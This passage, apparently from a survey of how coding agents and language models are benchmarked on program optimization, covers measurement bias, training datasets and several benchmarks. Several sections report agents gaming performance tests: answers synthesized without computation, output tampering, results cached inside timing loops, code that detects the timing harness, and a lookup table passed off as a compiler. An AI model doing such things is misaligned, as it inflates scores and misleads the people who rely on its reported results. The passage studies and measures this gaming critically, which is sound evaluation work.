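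Repeating a benchmark doesn't remove measurement bias, an error that is the same in every run with the same setup. In *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!* (2009), Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues showed that details that seem too minor to report can decide whether -O3 appears to beat -O2. Two examples are the total size of a Unix user's environment variables and the order in which the linker combines a program's files. These details shift the positions of code and data in memory, which affects how well they fit the processor's caches and other internal structures. They also surveyed 133 research papers and found none that dealt adequately with the problem.

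A simulator can have the same bias, because it times each program with one memory layout on one model of processor. The remedy is to vary the setup, for example by randomizing the link order or using several machines.

### The same patch on four machines

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, checked whether the speedups from human developers' patches in three benchmarks, GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency, still appear on different machines. All three benchmarks take performance fixes from open-source projects and compare an agent's patch with the human developer's. Chen and colleagues ran all 740 human patches three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine, with Intel and AMD processors that Google introduced between 2019 and 2025.

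| Benchmark | Human patches | Faster than the original in all 12 replays | Met the benchmark's own entry rule in all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 |

GSO generally requires every selected test to run at least 1.2× faster, so a patch that helps a great deal can fail because of one test. The patch must also pass all 12 replays. A patch with a 95% chance of meeting the rule in each replay would pass all 12 only 54% of the time if the replays were independent. The 39 GSO tasks that passed therefore have very robust speedups, and many of the other 63 still have real ones.

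SWE-Perf has a more basic problem, which is that its median gain was only 0.03% of the running time, against 54% for GSO and 56% for SWE-fficiency. Its timings varied less than those of the other two benchmarks, with a median standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points. SWE-Perf's score counts only the gain that the timings statistically support, so the raw gains are somewhat larger. Chen and colleagues suggest that the cause is the choice of tests. SWE-Perf uses the projects' existing unit tests, which check correctness and may hardly run the code that the patch made faster, while the other benchmarks use workloads chosen to run that code.

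Human developers wrote these patches, so timing artifacts don't depend on who wrote the edit. The artifacts matter for language models because researchers compare models on thousands of programs and automatically select the best attempts, which gives lucky timings many chances to be picked.

### Arrays cut to fit the tests

Shypula and colleagues inspected 120 randomly chosen pairs of original programs and rewrites by their strongest model. In 10 of them, the speedup came from reducing the constants that set array sizes. They warn that such gains may be spurious.

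Competition programmers often declare arrays much larger than they need. Declaring a large global array takes almost no time, because the operating system normally supplies the memory only when the program touches it. Filling or clearing the whole array does take time. For example, a C++ vector of a million 8-byte numbers starts with every element set to zero, so the program writes 8 MB before it reads any input. That takes on the order of a millisecond, about as long as everything else in a very short program. Cutting the vector to 1,000 elements removes nearly all of this work.

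If no test has more than 1,000 items, the new program passes them all. On an input of 50,000 items, which the original handled correctly, the new program writes past the end of the array. C++ doesn't normally check for this, so the program may crash, overwrite other variables and print a wrong answer, or happen to work.

The edit is harmless if the problem guarantees at most 1,000 items. The competitor who wrote the program could check this in the problem statement, but the prompt quoted earlier gave the model only the program. The model's main evidence of how large the inputs could be was the size of the original array, which the edit discarded.

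The tests were more thorough than in many studies. CodeNet supplied an average of four per problem, and Shypula and colleagues added tests that a language model had generated for an earlier project, which brought the median to 104 per problem in the test set. However, they removed a small number of tests that took more than two minutes in the simulator. Tests with large inputs are the most likely to run that long, and they are also the ones that would expose an array that is too small. A simple check would be to run both programs on the largest input that the original program's arrays could hold.

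### Programs rewritten for the evaluator

An agent that can read the test code has more ways to produce a speedup that exists only in the benchmark. In *PERFOPT-Bench*, Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe what several agents did with that access. The benchmark has 12 tasks, each built around a correct but deliberately slow C program. The median program is about 15,000 lines long. They used a language model to plant problems such as poor compiler settings, wasteful memory access and calculations that don't use vector instructions, and an expert then chose the final 12 tasks.

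The agent receives the program, a description of the performance problem, a benchmark program and a test script. It doesn't see the reference solution or the hidden tests. After it finishes, a hidden evaluator compiles the original and the rewrite, checks that the rewrite is correct and times both repeatedly. Cui and colleagues tested seven combinations of a model and an agent framework, the software that lets the model edit files and run commands.

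In the first round, a few combinations had speedups that ordinary optimization could hardly explain, including 492.8×, 110× and 107.9×. The largest speedup in the final results is 23.5×. Cui and colleagues used an automated screen to flag suspicious cases, then examined the hidden test results, timing logs, code and the record of the agent's actions. An expert on software performance judged the unclear cases. When they found a shortcut, they threw out the result and reran the task with explicit rules against it.

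| Task | Model and framework | Shortcut | Speedup in the new run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text processor | GPT-5.5 in OpenCode | Answer synthesis | 11.9× |
| Text processor | GPT-5.5 in Codex | Answer synthesis and output tampering | 10.3× |
| Build settings | GPT-5.5 in OpenCode | Semantic bypass | 1.2× |
| Build settings | GPT-5.5 in Codex | Semantic bypass | 1.1× |
| Sparse equation solver | GPT-5.5 in Codex | Answer synthesis | 13.1× |
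| Sparse equation solver | Kimi K2.6 in OpenCode | Answer synthesis | 1.0× |
| Climate model | GPT-5.5 in OpenCode | Build-artifact substitution | No valid result |

Answer synthesis produces the expected output without doing the calculation, and a semantic bypass skips work that the program is supposed to do. Cui and colleagues describe one case in which the agent did not change the final test code, but found regularities in how that code called the program and changed the program to suit them.

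The rules for the new runs suggest what such regularities look like. They forbid agents to hard-code the benchmark's workload sizes, random seeds or order of calls, or to intercept the timing functions. They also require a dictionary lookup to return a value the program stored, not one derived from the key. Suppose a benchmark stores 17 under "key17", 18 under "key18" and so on, then looks them up. A program could skip the storage and read each answer off its key. It would be very fast and pass the test, but be useless as a dictionary.

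On the sparse equation solver, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 used the same kind of shortcut, which hid a large difference in what they could do. With the shortcut forbidden, GPT-5.5 made the solver 13.1× faster, while Kimi K2.6's version was no faster than the original.

Cui and colleagues found shortcuts most often with GPT-5.5 and saw no comparable evidence in the GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4 Pro runs they examined. They present this as an observation from a limited audit, not a measured rate. One expert reviewed the suspicious cases, and each combination had only one run per task. An audit that starts from implausibly large speedups is also likely to miss shortcuts that produce plausible ones, such as 5× on a task where a legitimate optimization gives 10×.

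### Fitting a program to its workload

Programmers also fit programs to particular inputs for good reasons. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that what the agents did resembles profile-guided optimization, in which the compiler uses a record of sample runs. Both adapt the program to an observed workload.

They distinguish the two by what the optimizer treats as part of the solution. Profile-guided optimization uses the samples as evidence about future inputs, and the program still does all its work on any input. The agents instead relied on the benchmark's particular inputs, checking procedure or expected outputs, so they solved one instance of the problem rather than the class it represented.

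Cui and colleagues turn this into a rule. If someone replaces the benchmark's contents or the hidden test data with equivalent instances, the same optimization idea should keep a similar benefit. They tell agents in advance that the final evaluation may use a different benchmark with randomized tests. They also accept that the rule is not right for every purpose, since a company that runs one fixed workload every night may reasonably want a program specialized to it. (A later section, "Legitimate optimization or specification gaming", takes up whether such edits count as gaming.)

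### Real projects and HackDetector

Agents took similar shortcuts in GSO, whose projects include NumPy and Pandas. In the original 2025 study, Shetty and colleagues found that agents often added fast paths for the inputs in the performance test they had been shown. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini gave a NumPy text-alignment function a fast path that worked only for arrays of matching shape. It also used a project's startup file to replace library functions with versions that handled one common case, such as the default format for monthly dates.

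In their prompt, Shetty and colleagues told the agents to make general improvements and not to overoptimize for the specific inputs in the script. They reported at the time that their tests caught edits tailored to those inputs, but warned that monitoring would remain necessary.

By November 2025, tests alone were no longer enough to identify real speedups. Shetty and Jain (2025) reported that agents were storing the results of earlier calls, interfering with the evaluation software, fitting their code to the test inputs and even deleting features to make programs look faster. They built an automated judge, HackDetector, to examine patches that pass the tests for correctness and speed. It gives GPT-5 the relevant tests, the human expert's patch, the model's patch and short criteria for telling improvement from gaming. It then asks GPT-5 several times, independently, whether the patch is a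 hack, and takes the majority verdict.

Shetty and Jain ran HackDetector on recent models' attempts, including attempts that had failed the correctness tests. On average, it classified 30% of a model's attempts as hacks. The correctness tests caught only about two in five of these hacks, and those that passed made up 18% of all attempts. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 had the highest rates, with hacks that passed the tests making up as much as 30% of their attempts.

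The effect on GSO's main score is smaller, because many crude tricks don't reach the required 95% of the human expert's speedup. Hack rates fall as the required speedup rises. The GSO leaderboard now has a "hack-adjusted" column that penalizes the hacks HackDetector finds.

The hack rates depend on a model's judgement. Shetty and Jain tuned the system by manually checking hundreds of the hacks it had detected. These checks show how often a flagged patch is really a hack, but provide little evidence about the hacks the system misses.

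*PerfAgent* (2026) reports that the most frequent hack observed on GSO and SWE-fficiency was caching results inside the benchmark's timing loop. To get a stable measurement, a harness often calls a function many times with the same input. Suppose it makes 100 calls of 10 milliseconds each. If the function caches its first answer, the other 99 calls take almost no time, and the harness reports a speedup of nearly 100×. Every answer is still correct, which is why a judge that reads the code can help. A user who calls the function once on each new input gains nothing and incurs a small overhead for storing the result.

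SWE-fficiency's detector missed this pattern when used alone, and GSO's judge was better at finding it. SWE-fficiency's detector instead looks for code that examines the chain of function calls that led to it. Such code can recognize a timing loop and run a fast version there, then run a proper version during the correctness tests. *PerfAgent* recommends using both.

Scores on GSO have risen quickly. In the original study, every model solved fewer than 5% of the tasks in a single attempt. In public scores that Chen and colleagues collected up to 30 April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had 41.2%, GPT-5.2 27.5%, Claude Opus 4.5 26.5% and Gemini 3 Pro 18.6%. They don't state whether these scores are hack-adjusted. GSO has 102 tasks, so GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 are only one task apart.

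### Testing whether a gain transfers

The rule in PERFOPT-Bench suggests a transfer test. The tester runs the rewritten program, unchanged, under different conditions and checks whether it still gives correct results at a similar speedup. The tester doesn't have to judge what the model intended. The outcome depends on which condition changes, as the table shows for five edits to a program that spends most of its running time on input and output.

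| Edit | New inputs of the same size | Inputs at the problem's stated limit | Original inputs, each timed once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster reading of the input | Gain remains | Gain remains | Gain remains |
| No real change, lucky timing | Gain usually disappears | Gain usually disappears | Gain usually disappears |
| Array cut to the largest test | Gain remains | Crash or wrong answers | Gain remains |
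| Stored answers to the tests | Wrong answers | Wrong answers | Gain remains |
| Results cached in the timing loop | Gain remains | Gain remains | Gain disappears |

New inputs alone would catch stored answers, but they would miss the shortened array and the caching if the harness still repeats its calls. Faster reading gives a real speedup, but only by a constant factor. Passing a transfer test therefore doesn't show whether an edit improved the algorithm. Showing that requires a scaling test.

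*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses a transfer test on a large scale, and its main study concerns correctness. Agents build programs from a written specification while seeing one set of tests, and a hidden set then checks the same features in combination. When asked to write a C compiler, one agent produced a 2,900-line table that recognized the visible test programs and returned stored outputs. It scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the hidden ones. An earlier attempt in the same run was a real compiler that scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the hidden ones, but the search procedure kept the table because it selected on visible scores.

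An appendix contains an earlier optimization study by Zhao and colleagues. They gave three models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5) 100 steps each to improve a program against a public score, then measured a private score that the models had never seen. They labelled a result as reward hacking, meaning a gain in the score without the intended improvement, if the public score had improved and the private one had not.

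In the first set of tasks, models sped up 43 GPU kernels, small routines that do the heavy arithmetic of training neural networks on graphics processors. The public score was the speedup of the kernel on its own, and the private score was the training speed of a complete model that used it. Of these optimizations, 73.8% improved only the public score. The gap between the share of tasks with a public gain and the share with a private gain grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100, so most of the later progress was on the public score alone.

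The 73.8% counted as hacking includes kernels that did not exploit the benchmark. By Amdahl's law, if a kernel takes 2% of the training time, doubling its speed makes training only 1.01× as fast. If the measured training speedup has a standard deviation of 2%, about three in ten of these genuine improvements will appear to have no effect and be counted as hacking. Timing noise can also add unchanged kernels to the count. After 100 steps, an unchanged kernel's best public score will almost certainly be above 1× by chance, and its private score will be at or below 1× about half the time. A kernel that fails the private test is also counted, whether the model exploited the public test or made a mistake.

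Some of the failures may well be exploits. Zhao and colleagues note that a single edit can disable the calculation of gradients (which training needs), specialize to a few array shapes or change global precision settings. But the percentage is best read as the share of measured kernel speedups that brought no measurable benefit to a training run, whatever the cause. That share is what matters to someone paying for the run.

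The second set consisted of 10 problems from ALE-Bench, a collection of programming contests on tasks such as scheduling and packing. On these problems, 46.8% of the optimizations improved the score on the public instances but not on the full private set. The contests score solution quality rather than running time, so this figure is evidence of overfitting to a small sample of inputs, but not direct evidence about speedups. The rate ranged from 33% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 56% for GPT-5.1-Codex in the basic setup.

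Zhao and colleagues also had the model review its own history for signs of hacking during the search. Without these reviews, the hacking rate on the GPU kernels was 78.5%. Running a review after each step with a probability of 15% lowered the rate to 61.5%, but probabilities of 10% and 20% left it at about 80%. Running a review whenever the public score improved lowered the rate to 59.1% on the kernels but raised it from 44.1% to 64.8% on the contest problems. These results are too irregular for self-review to replace a private test.

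### A precedent from processor benchmarks

Processor manufacturers were tempted to do the same long before language models existed. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), an industry body, publishes the SPEC CPU suite mentioned earlier, and manufacturers advertise their results on it. A compiler can detect a benchmark program and apply special optimizations to it, so a result may reflect those optimizations more than the speed of the processor.

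SPEC's rules for the 2017 version of the suite don't forbid compiler writers to study the benchmarks, but they require an optimization to produce correct code and improve performance for a class of programs larger than a single benchmark. They also expect the vendor to offer the optimization for general use. Vendors may use profile-guided optimization for "peak" results, the more permissive of the two categories, but they must collect the profile on training inputs, not on the inputs used for scoring.

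In early 2024, SPEC marked more than 2,600 published results as non-compliant because they used certain versions of Intel's compiler. The compiler had applied a transformation to one benchmark, xalancbmk, which converts XML documents into other formats. SPEC concluded that the transformation relied on advance knowledge of the benchmark's code and data and would help few other programs.

SPEC combines the ten programs in its integer suite with a geometric mean, so doubling the speed of one program raises the overall score by a factor of 2^(1/10), or about 7%, which is a useful margin when two competing processors are close.

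## What models trained on competition programs change

Much of the evidence about which edits models learn to make comes from the PIE study, which Shypula and colleagues presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2024. The models they trained, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Meta's Code Llama, are long out of date, but the study still matters because later researchers reuse its programs and scoring, and because Shypula's team read a sample of the edits by hand.

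### Pairs from one programmer's submissions

The programs come from CodeNet, where the same contestant often has several solutions to one problem. Shypula and colleagues paired each accepted solution with any later accepted solution by the same contestant to the same problem that ran more than 10% faster in the gem5 simulator. This gave 77,967 training pairs from 1,474 problems. The test set has 978 pairs from 41 other problems, or about 24 per problem, so one very good solution can raise a model's score on all the programs for that problem.

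Keeping only accepted solutions probably tilts the data towards small edits. Contest sites reject programs that exceed the time limit, which gives contestants a strong reason to look for a better algorithm. Because the data excludes rejected programs, it has no pairs that match a program that was too slow with its faster replacement. The remaining pairs show people speeding up programs that had already passed, some by finding a better method and others only by tidying the code.

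Shypula and colleagues tried several ways of using the pairs. The simplest was fine-tuning, which means further training an existing model on examples of one task. In one version, they used only 4,085 pairs with the highest speedups, at most four per problem. In another, they used all the pairs but tagged each fast program from 1 to 10 by how it ranked among everyone's solutions to the same problem, then asked the trained model for programs tagged 10. In a third, they added 1,485 synthetic pairs. To make these, they had GPT-3.5 write new programs and a fine-tuned copy of it speed them up, and they kept pairs with a speedup of at least 5×.

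| Model and method | Mean speedup, one attempt | Mean speedup, best of 8 | Share at least 10% faster, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, told to improve the program | 1.15× | 1.31× | 21% |
| GPT-4, asked to plan the edit first | 1.32× | 1.58× | 43% |
| GPT-4, shown four similar pairs | 2.53× | 3.93× | 76% |
| Code Llama 13B, trained on all pairs | 1.52× | 2.71× | 44% |
| Code Llama 13B, all pairs with tags | 2.95× | 5.65× | 67% |
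| GPT-3.5, trained on the highest-speedup pairs | 2.70× | 6.74× | 87% |
| GPT-3.5, the same plus synthetic pairs | 3.02× | 6.86× | 88% |

All these speedups are over a baseline compiled at -O3. Shypula and colleagues compare the 6.86× with 3.66×, the average speedup that human programmers achieved on the test programs. The model had eight attempts at each program. With one attempt, its average speedup was 3.02×, partly because only 62% of its first attempts were correct. Selection also favors the human average, because the test set includes only pairs in which the programmer had made the program faster.

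Programmers' own next versions of their programs gave an average speedup of 3.66×. The fastest human submission to each problem would give 9.56×, and the best model reached 9.64× with 40 attempts per program.

### The inspection of 120 edits

Shypula and colleagues took a random sample of 120 programs that their best model had rewritten and sorted the changes into four types.

| Type of edit | Share | Examples they give |
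|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 34.15% | Recursion replaced by dynamic programming (solving each subproblem once and storing the answer), formulas, bit manipulation, removal of redundant checks |
| Input and output | 26.02% | cin and cout replaced by scanf and printf, a different way of reading strings |
| Data structure | 21.14% | Vectors replaced by arrays, pointers removed, hash maps |
| Miscellaneous | 18.70% | Unnecessary initialization removed, costly functions replaced by stored constants |

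The percentages match 42, 32, 26 and 23 labels, 123 in total. If every pair got at least one label, no more than three of the 120 got a second. Yet three of the five rewrites that Shypula and colleagues print change the I/O as well as the method or the loop, including the one that replaces sorting with a running maximum and minimum. They chose these rewrites as illustrations, so the examples may not be typical. But 26% is probably the share of programs in which I/O was the main change, and the share in which the model changed the I/O at all is likely higher.

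The "algorithmic" type doesn't match the definition of an algorithmic gain used here. It includes bit manipulation and the removal of redundant checks, which usually make each step faster without changing how the work grows with input size. Switching to a hash map counts as a data-structure edit instead, even though it can replace a search through a whole list with a single look-up. The true share of algorithmic gains could therefore be lower or higher than 34%.

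The sample is also small, at 120 programs. The 95% interval is about 26% to 43% for algorithmic edits and about 18% to 34% for I/O edits, so the data are consistent with the two being equally common.

These counts include the ten array-shrinking edits described earlier, and they don't measure how much of the 6.86× came from each type of edit. A later study gives a rough idea. Ye, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *A Problem-Oriented Perspective and Anchor Verification for Code Optimization*, timed 20 pairs from the test set and grouped them by type of edit. The four types they call global, such as switching to dynamic programming or a greedy method, had average speedups between 5.1× and 15.4×. The three types they call local, such as loop unrolling and better cache use, had speedups between 1.8× and 3.3×.

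These two groups have average speedups of 10.3× and 2.4×. If the 42 algorithmic edits in the PIE sample had the first speedup and the other 81 edits had the second, algorithmic edits would account for 34% of the edits, 58% of the summed log speedups and 78% of the gain in the arithmetic mean. This is only an illustration, because the 20 pairs cover seven types, with about three pairs each, and none of those types is I/O.

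The lack of I/O edits also limits what a check on real hardware can show. Ye and colleagues ran the same 20 pairs on an Intel server and measured an average speedup of 6.1×, against 6.9× in gem5, so the simulator seems reasonably accurate for edits to the calculation. It could be least accurate for I/O edits, if it ignores the time the operating system takes.

### Pairing different people's solutions

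Ye and colleagues argue that models learn local edits from PIE because both programs in a pair come from the same person, who usually keeps the original approach and refines it. They built a second dataset, PCO, from the same submissions. For each problem, they ordered everyone's accepted solutions by running time and paired programs along that list. Ten contestants with five solutions each give 100 possible pairs if programs are paired only with others by the same person, and 1,225 if they can be paired across contestants. They kept the pairs with the highest speedups, as many for each problem as PIE has, so both datasets contain 77,967 pairs.

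Ye and colleagues compared how much the slow and fast programs in each pair differ. One measure counted the changes needed to turn the slow program's control-flow graph, a diagram of the order in which its parts can run, into the fast program's. The average was much higher in PCO than in PIE. They also classified 100 pairs from each dataset by hand and found that global algorithmic changes were a minority in PIE and a majority in PCO. GPT-4, given the same task, found more algorithmic changes than the human readers had, mainly because it tended to put any large change in that category.

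The graph measure could have a similar weakness, since two strangers' programs often look quite different even when they use the same method. Some of the examples that Ye and colleagues print suggest this. One problem asks where to split a list so that the sums of the two parts are as close as possible. A contestant's first solution stores running totals and then tries every split, and the same person's second version does this from the other end and avoids a multiplication. Another contestant's solution keeps two sums instead of storing running totals. Ye and colleagues call this last solution a more efficient algorithm, but all three programs take a number of steps proportional to the length of the list, so the gain is a constant factor.

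Another problem gives a collection of intervals and asks, for many ranges, how many of the intervals lie inside each range. One contestant's first solution works out answers recursively and stores each one. With N possible endpoints it needs about N² steps in total, plus one look-up per question. The revised version does up to N binary searches for every question, which is much more work when there are many questions. It also turns off cin's synchronization and replaces `endl` with `'\n'`. A pair in PIE has to show a speedup, so if this one was included, the cause was probably the I/O or tests with few questions. A model trained on such a pair would see a worse method presented as an improvement. (Ye and colleagues describe the revision as the better method, but they compare the cost of a single question and leave out the stored answers.)

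PCO also contains clear algorithmic gains. In one pair, the slow program tries every start and end to count the stretches of a list that add up to a given number, which takes about n²/2 steps for a list of n numbers. The fast one uses running totals and a hash table and takes about n steps. But it first clears a table of 200,003 entries, so it does more work than the slow one on lists shorter than about 600 numbers.

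Ye and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on each dataset. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, an open model from Alibaba, produced the highest speedups on both.

| Training data | Speedup, one attempt | Speedup, best of 8 | Correct, one attempt | Correct, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE | 2.95× | 4.11× | 46.5% | 88.0% |
| PCO | 5.22× | 7.22× | 61.6% | 83.0% |

They then used a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, to find out why PCO works better. All the speedups below are for one attempt.

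| Training data for the 7B model | Speedup |
|---|---|
| PIE, all pairs | 2.80× |
| Different people's solutions, pairs chosen at random | 4.56× |
| Different people's solutions, highest speedups (PCO) | 4.73× |
| The 40% of PCO with the largest changes in structure | 4.48× |
| A random 40% of PCO | 4.11× |
| The 40% of PCO with the smallest changes in structure | 3.75× |

Pairing different people's solutions accounts for most of the improvement, and choosing the highest speedups adds little. Large changes in structure also help. But the subset with the smallest changes still gave a much better result than PIE with less than half as many pairs, so local edits in the training data can't be the whole reason for PIE's lower score. Another likely reason is that the fast programs in PCO are faster. The experiment with random pairs used the same number of pairs from the same problems, but it didn't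 match the size of the speedups, and solutions by two different people probably differ more in speed than successive versions by one person.

The PIE tags support this explanation. When Shypula and colleagues kept the single-author pairs but tagged each fast program with its rank among all solutions, Code Llama 13B's speedup with eight attempts rose from 2.71× to 5.65×. Ye and colleagues' Code Llama 13B, trained on PCO without tags, reached 4.89×. The comparison is loose because the two groups trained their models differently, but it suggests that a model can learn larger improvements from single-author pairs if the training data marks which results were good.

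Models trained on PCO still made many errors. Of 100 rewrites that failed the tests, Ye and colleagues found that 53 did the wrong calculation, 16 did not compile, and 31 did the right calculation but handled the input or output format wrongly. Each change to I/O routines for speed risks such formatting errors, though rewriting the whole program can also cause them.

Many of these errors can be fixed without more training. Ye and colleagues had a model generate test inputs, ran the slow original program to get the correct outputs, and gave a model one chance to correct any program whose outputs didn't match. With DeepSeek-V3 making the corrections, the 32B model's speedup rose from 5.22× to 6.08×, and the share of correct programs rose from 61.6% to 74.5%.

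### Newer models without training on PIE

Newer models do better on PIE than GPT-4 did in 2023, but in the studies by Ye and by Anupam they stayed below the average human when given only an instruction. Ye and colleagues measured 2.77× for GPT-4o and 3.02× for DeepSeek-V3, with eight attempts and a prompt that asked for a plan first. Anupam, Shypula and Bastani (2025), in *LLM Program Optimization via Retrieval Augmented Search*, measured 2.31× for GPT-4o, 1.73× for Qwen3-Coder and 2.89× for DeepSeek 3.2, with 32 attempts and a prompt that didn't ask for a plan. The human figure in their setup was 3.63×.

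GPT-4o scored lower with 32 attempts than with eight, so the prompt and the choice of tests affect the score as much as the number of attempts does. Anupam and colleagues timed each program on five fixed tests instead of the full set. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what models released in 2026 would achieve.

The same models did far better with examples in the prompt. Anupam and colleagues' method, retrieval-augmented search, draws its examples from about 4,000 of PIE's highest-speedup pairs. The model first describes the target program's algorithm in one sentence. The system then finds the eight training pairs whose slow programs have the most similar descriptions. The model rewrites the program eight times, each time with a different pair as its example, and the fastest correct rewrite becomes the starting point for the next round. Four rounds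 produce 32 rewrites, the same number as the other methods in the table.

| Method | GPT-4o | Qwen3-Coder | DeepSeek 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 2.31× | 1.73× | 2.89× |
| Examples with similar code, one round | 4.43× | 4.23× | 7.03× |
| Examples with similar code, four rounds | 5.84× | 4.93× | 7.62× |
| Retrieval-augmented search | 8.03× | 8.70× | 9.18× |
| Aegis | 6.08× | 5.37× | 6.48× |

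The models were not retrained between rows, so Qwen3-Coder could evidently write programs that were 8.7× faster on average, but it rarely did so when the prompt only asked for a faster program. Searching by description works better than searching by code, probably because programs that solve the same kind of problem can have very different code. Anupam and colleagues also checked ten of DeepSeek's rewrites with a tool that tries to prove two programs equivalent. It confirmed eight, and the other two differed only slightly, one of them by printing extra newlines. The tool can't handle many C++ features, so these ten were simpler to check than most.

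Aegis is a variant of retrieval-augmented search that makes smaller edits so that a person can follow them more easily. A model splits each training pair into a series of single changes, writes out the program after each one, and describes the change in general terms. The search then retrieves single changes instead of whole rewrites. With GPT-4o, the edits were 17% shorter on average than those of the standard version, and the first edit was 30% shorter.

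The speedups were smaller with all three models. Anupam and colleagues suggest that this is because some of the single changes bring little speedup on their own, and because several of the retrieved changes may come from the same original pair, which gives the model less variety. The search procedure could also contribute, because it keeps only the fastest candidate in each round. A change that prepares the way for a better algorithm therefore loses to one that saves a little time immediately, such as faster I/O. The length of an edit is only a rough guide to its type. Replacing a summing loop with n(n + 1)/2 is an algorithmic gain but changes only a few dozen characters, far fewer than an input/output trick such as rewriting all of a program's input code.

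## What coding agents change in real software

Functions in libraries such as NumPy and pandas usually work on data already in memory, so swapping cin for scanf, a common edit in the PIE sample, wouldn't speed them up. Coding agents instead make other small edits, such as storing results for reuse, skipping steps for inputs that don't need them, or replacing a Python loop with a call to compiled code.

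These libraries are also a hard test, because experienced developers have already optimized many of their functions. Agents fell well short of those developers on several benchmarks published up to mid-2026. In September 2026, however, three researchers in Ljubljana reported that an agent had made a mature scientific program several times faster and sped up two other computations by more than 100×, one of them with a new algorithm.

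### AlgoTune's numerical functions

*AlgoTune: Can Language Models Speed Up General-Purpose Numerical Programs?* (2025) describes a benchmark built from widely used functions, such as gzip compression and AES encryption. According to the research organization Epoch AI, which republishes the scores, domain experts contributed 154 tasks, each with a reference implementation from an established library such as SciPy, scikit-learn or CVXPY. The model must write correct code that runs faster than the reference. It can edit, run and profile its code (measure which parts take longest) until a fixed budget runs out, and the harness keeps the fastest correct version.

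The headline score is the harmonic mean of the speedups. Its reciprocal is the average share of the reference's running time that the model's versions need. A score of 2× means they need half the time on average. These are the top scores on AlgoTune's later leaderboard, with the share calculated from each.

| Model | Score | Running time still needed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2.05× | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 2.02× | 50% |
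| GPT-5.4 | 1.85× | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1.83× | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.77× | 56% |
| o4-mini | 1.72× | 58% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.70× | 59% |
| GPT-5 | 1.67× | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.52× | 66% |

Progress has been slow by this measure. OpenAI's o4-mini, released in April 2025, still ranks sixth, ahead of the newer GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All nine models are older than GPT-6 Astra, which Liu and colleagues tested on scientific applications.

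The AlgoTune score is also a poor measure of whether a model found better algorithms, because very large speedups barely raise a harmonic mean. If GPT-5.2 had raised its speedup on one task from 10× to 1,000×, its score would have risen by about 0.003. Someone has to read the code to find out what kind of gain it contains. The Ljubljana study, *Is Manual Software Optimization a Thing of the Past?* (Poličar, Špendl and Hočevar, 2026), summarizes the AlgoTune results as modest speedups over mature libraries, mostly from surface-level changes, with no algorithmic discoveries.

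CVXPY translates convex optimization problems into a standard form and passes them to a general solver, which improves its answer step by step. Suppose a task uses it to find, among all points with no negative coordinates, the one nearest to a given point. A surface-level edit would keep the solver but skip the translation. A better method would set every negative coordinate of the given point to zero, which gives the exact answer in one pass. AES encryption doesn't allow this kind of change, because the standard fixes the result of every round and a program can only compute the rounds more efficiently. A benchmark's choice of tasks therefore limits how many algorithmic gains any model could find.

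### SWE-fficiency and its score

*SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on whole libraries, using 498 performance fixes that developers had merged into nine Python libraries, including NumPy, pandas and SciPy. The agent receives the library from before the fix and a short script that uses it and runs slowly. It has three hours and up to 100 actions to make the script faster by editing the library. It must not break the existing tests that cover the code changed in the original fix. The median task has 7,723 such tests.

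Each task's score is the agent's speedup divided by the expert's. If the expert made the script 5× faster and the agent 1.2×, the ratio is 0.24. A patch that breaks a test counts as a speedup of 1×, which gives 0.2 on the same task. Ma and colleagues raise any ratio below 0.001 to 0.001, then combine the ratios with a harmonic mean. The table shows four of the 15 models they ran in the agent framework OpenHands.

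| Model | Score | Broke a test | Slower than before | Faster, but behind the expert | Faster than the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.024× | 35% | 11% | 33% | 21% |
| GPT-5 | 0.157× | 18% | 4% | 32% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.148× | 11% | 3% | 34% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.225× | 9% | 1% | 47% | 43% |

Ma and colleagues conclude that agents achieve on average less than 0.23× of the expert's speedup. This average does not reflect the best agents' typical results, since Claude Opus 4.5 beat the expert on 43% of the tasks and GPT-5.2 did so on more than half.

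The harmonic mean explains the apparent contradiction, because a few very low ratios dominate it. An agent that matched the expert on 95% of tasks and reached a hundredth of the expert's speedup on the other 5% would score 0.17×. The largest expert speedup in the collection is about 249,000×, so an agent that made that script 200× faster would still get the minimum ratio of 0.001. If it matched the expert on the other 497 tasks, its overall score would be 0.33×.

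This sensitivity makes it hard to judge progress from the score alone. In June 2026, the *SWE-fficiency* page on LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, listed MiniMax M3 at 0.348×, a figure that MiniMax reported itself. The rise from 0.225× to 0.348× could come from improvement on hundreds of tasks or on just one, since raising a single task from the minimum ratio to parity with the expert would lift Claude Opus 4.5's score to 0.41×.

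The outcome percentages are better evidence of progress. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months apart, the share of patches that broke a test fell from 35% to 9%, and the share that beat the expert doubled.

Ma and colleagues report that the score varies by less than 0.5% between runs, but they timed the same patches again, so this doesn't show how much the score would change if the agents attempted the tasks a second time. Their figures for GPT-5 mini are also inconsistent, at 0.039× in the main results, 0.019× in the discussion and 0.021× in the stability check.

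### Caches, fast paths and cheaper steps

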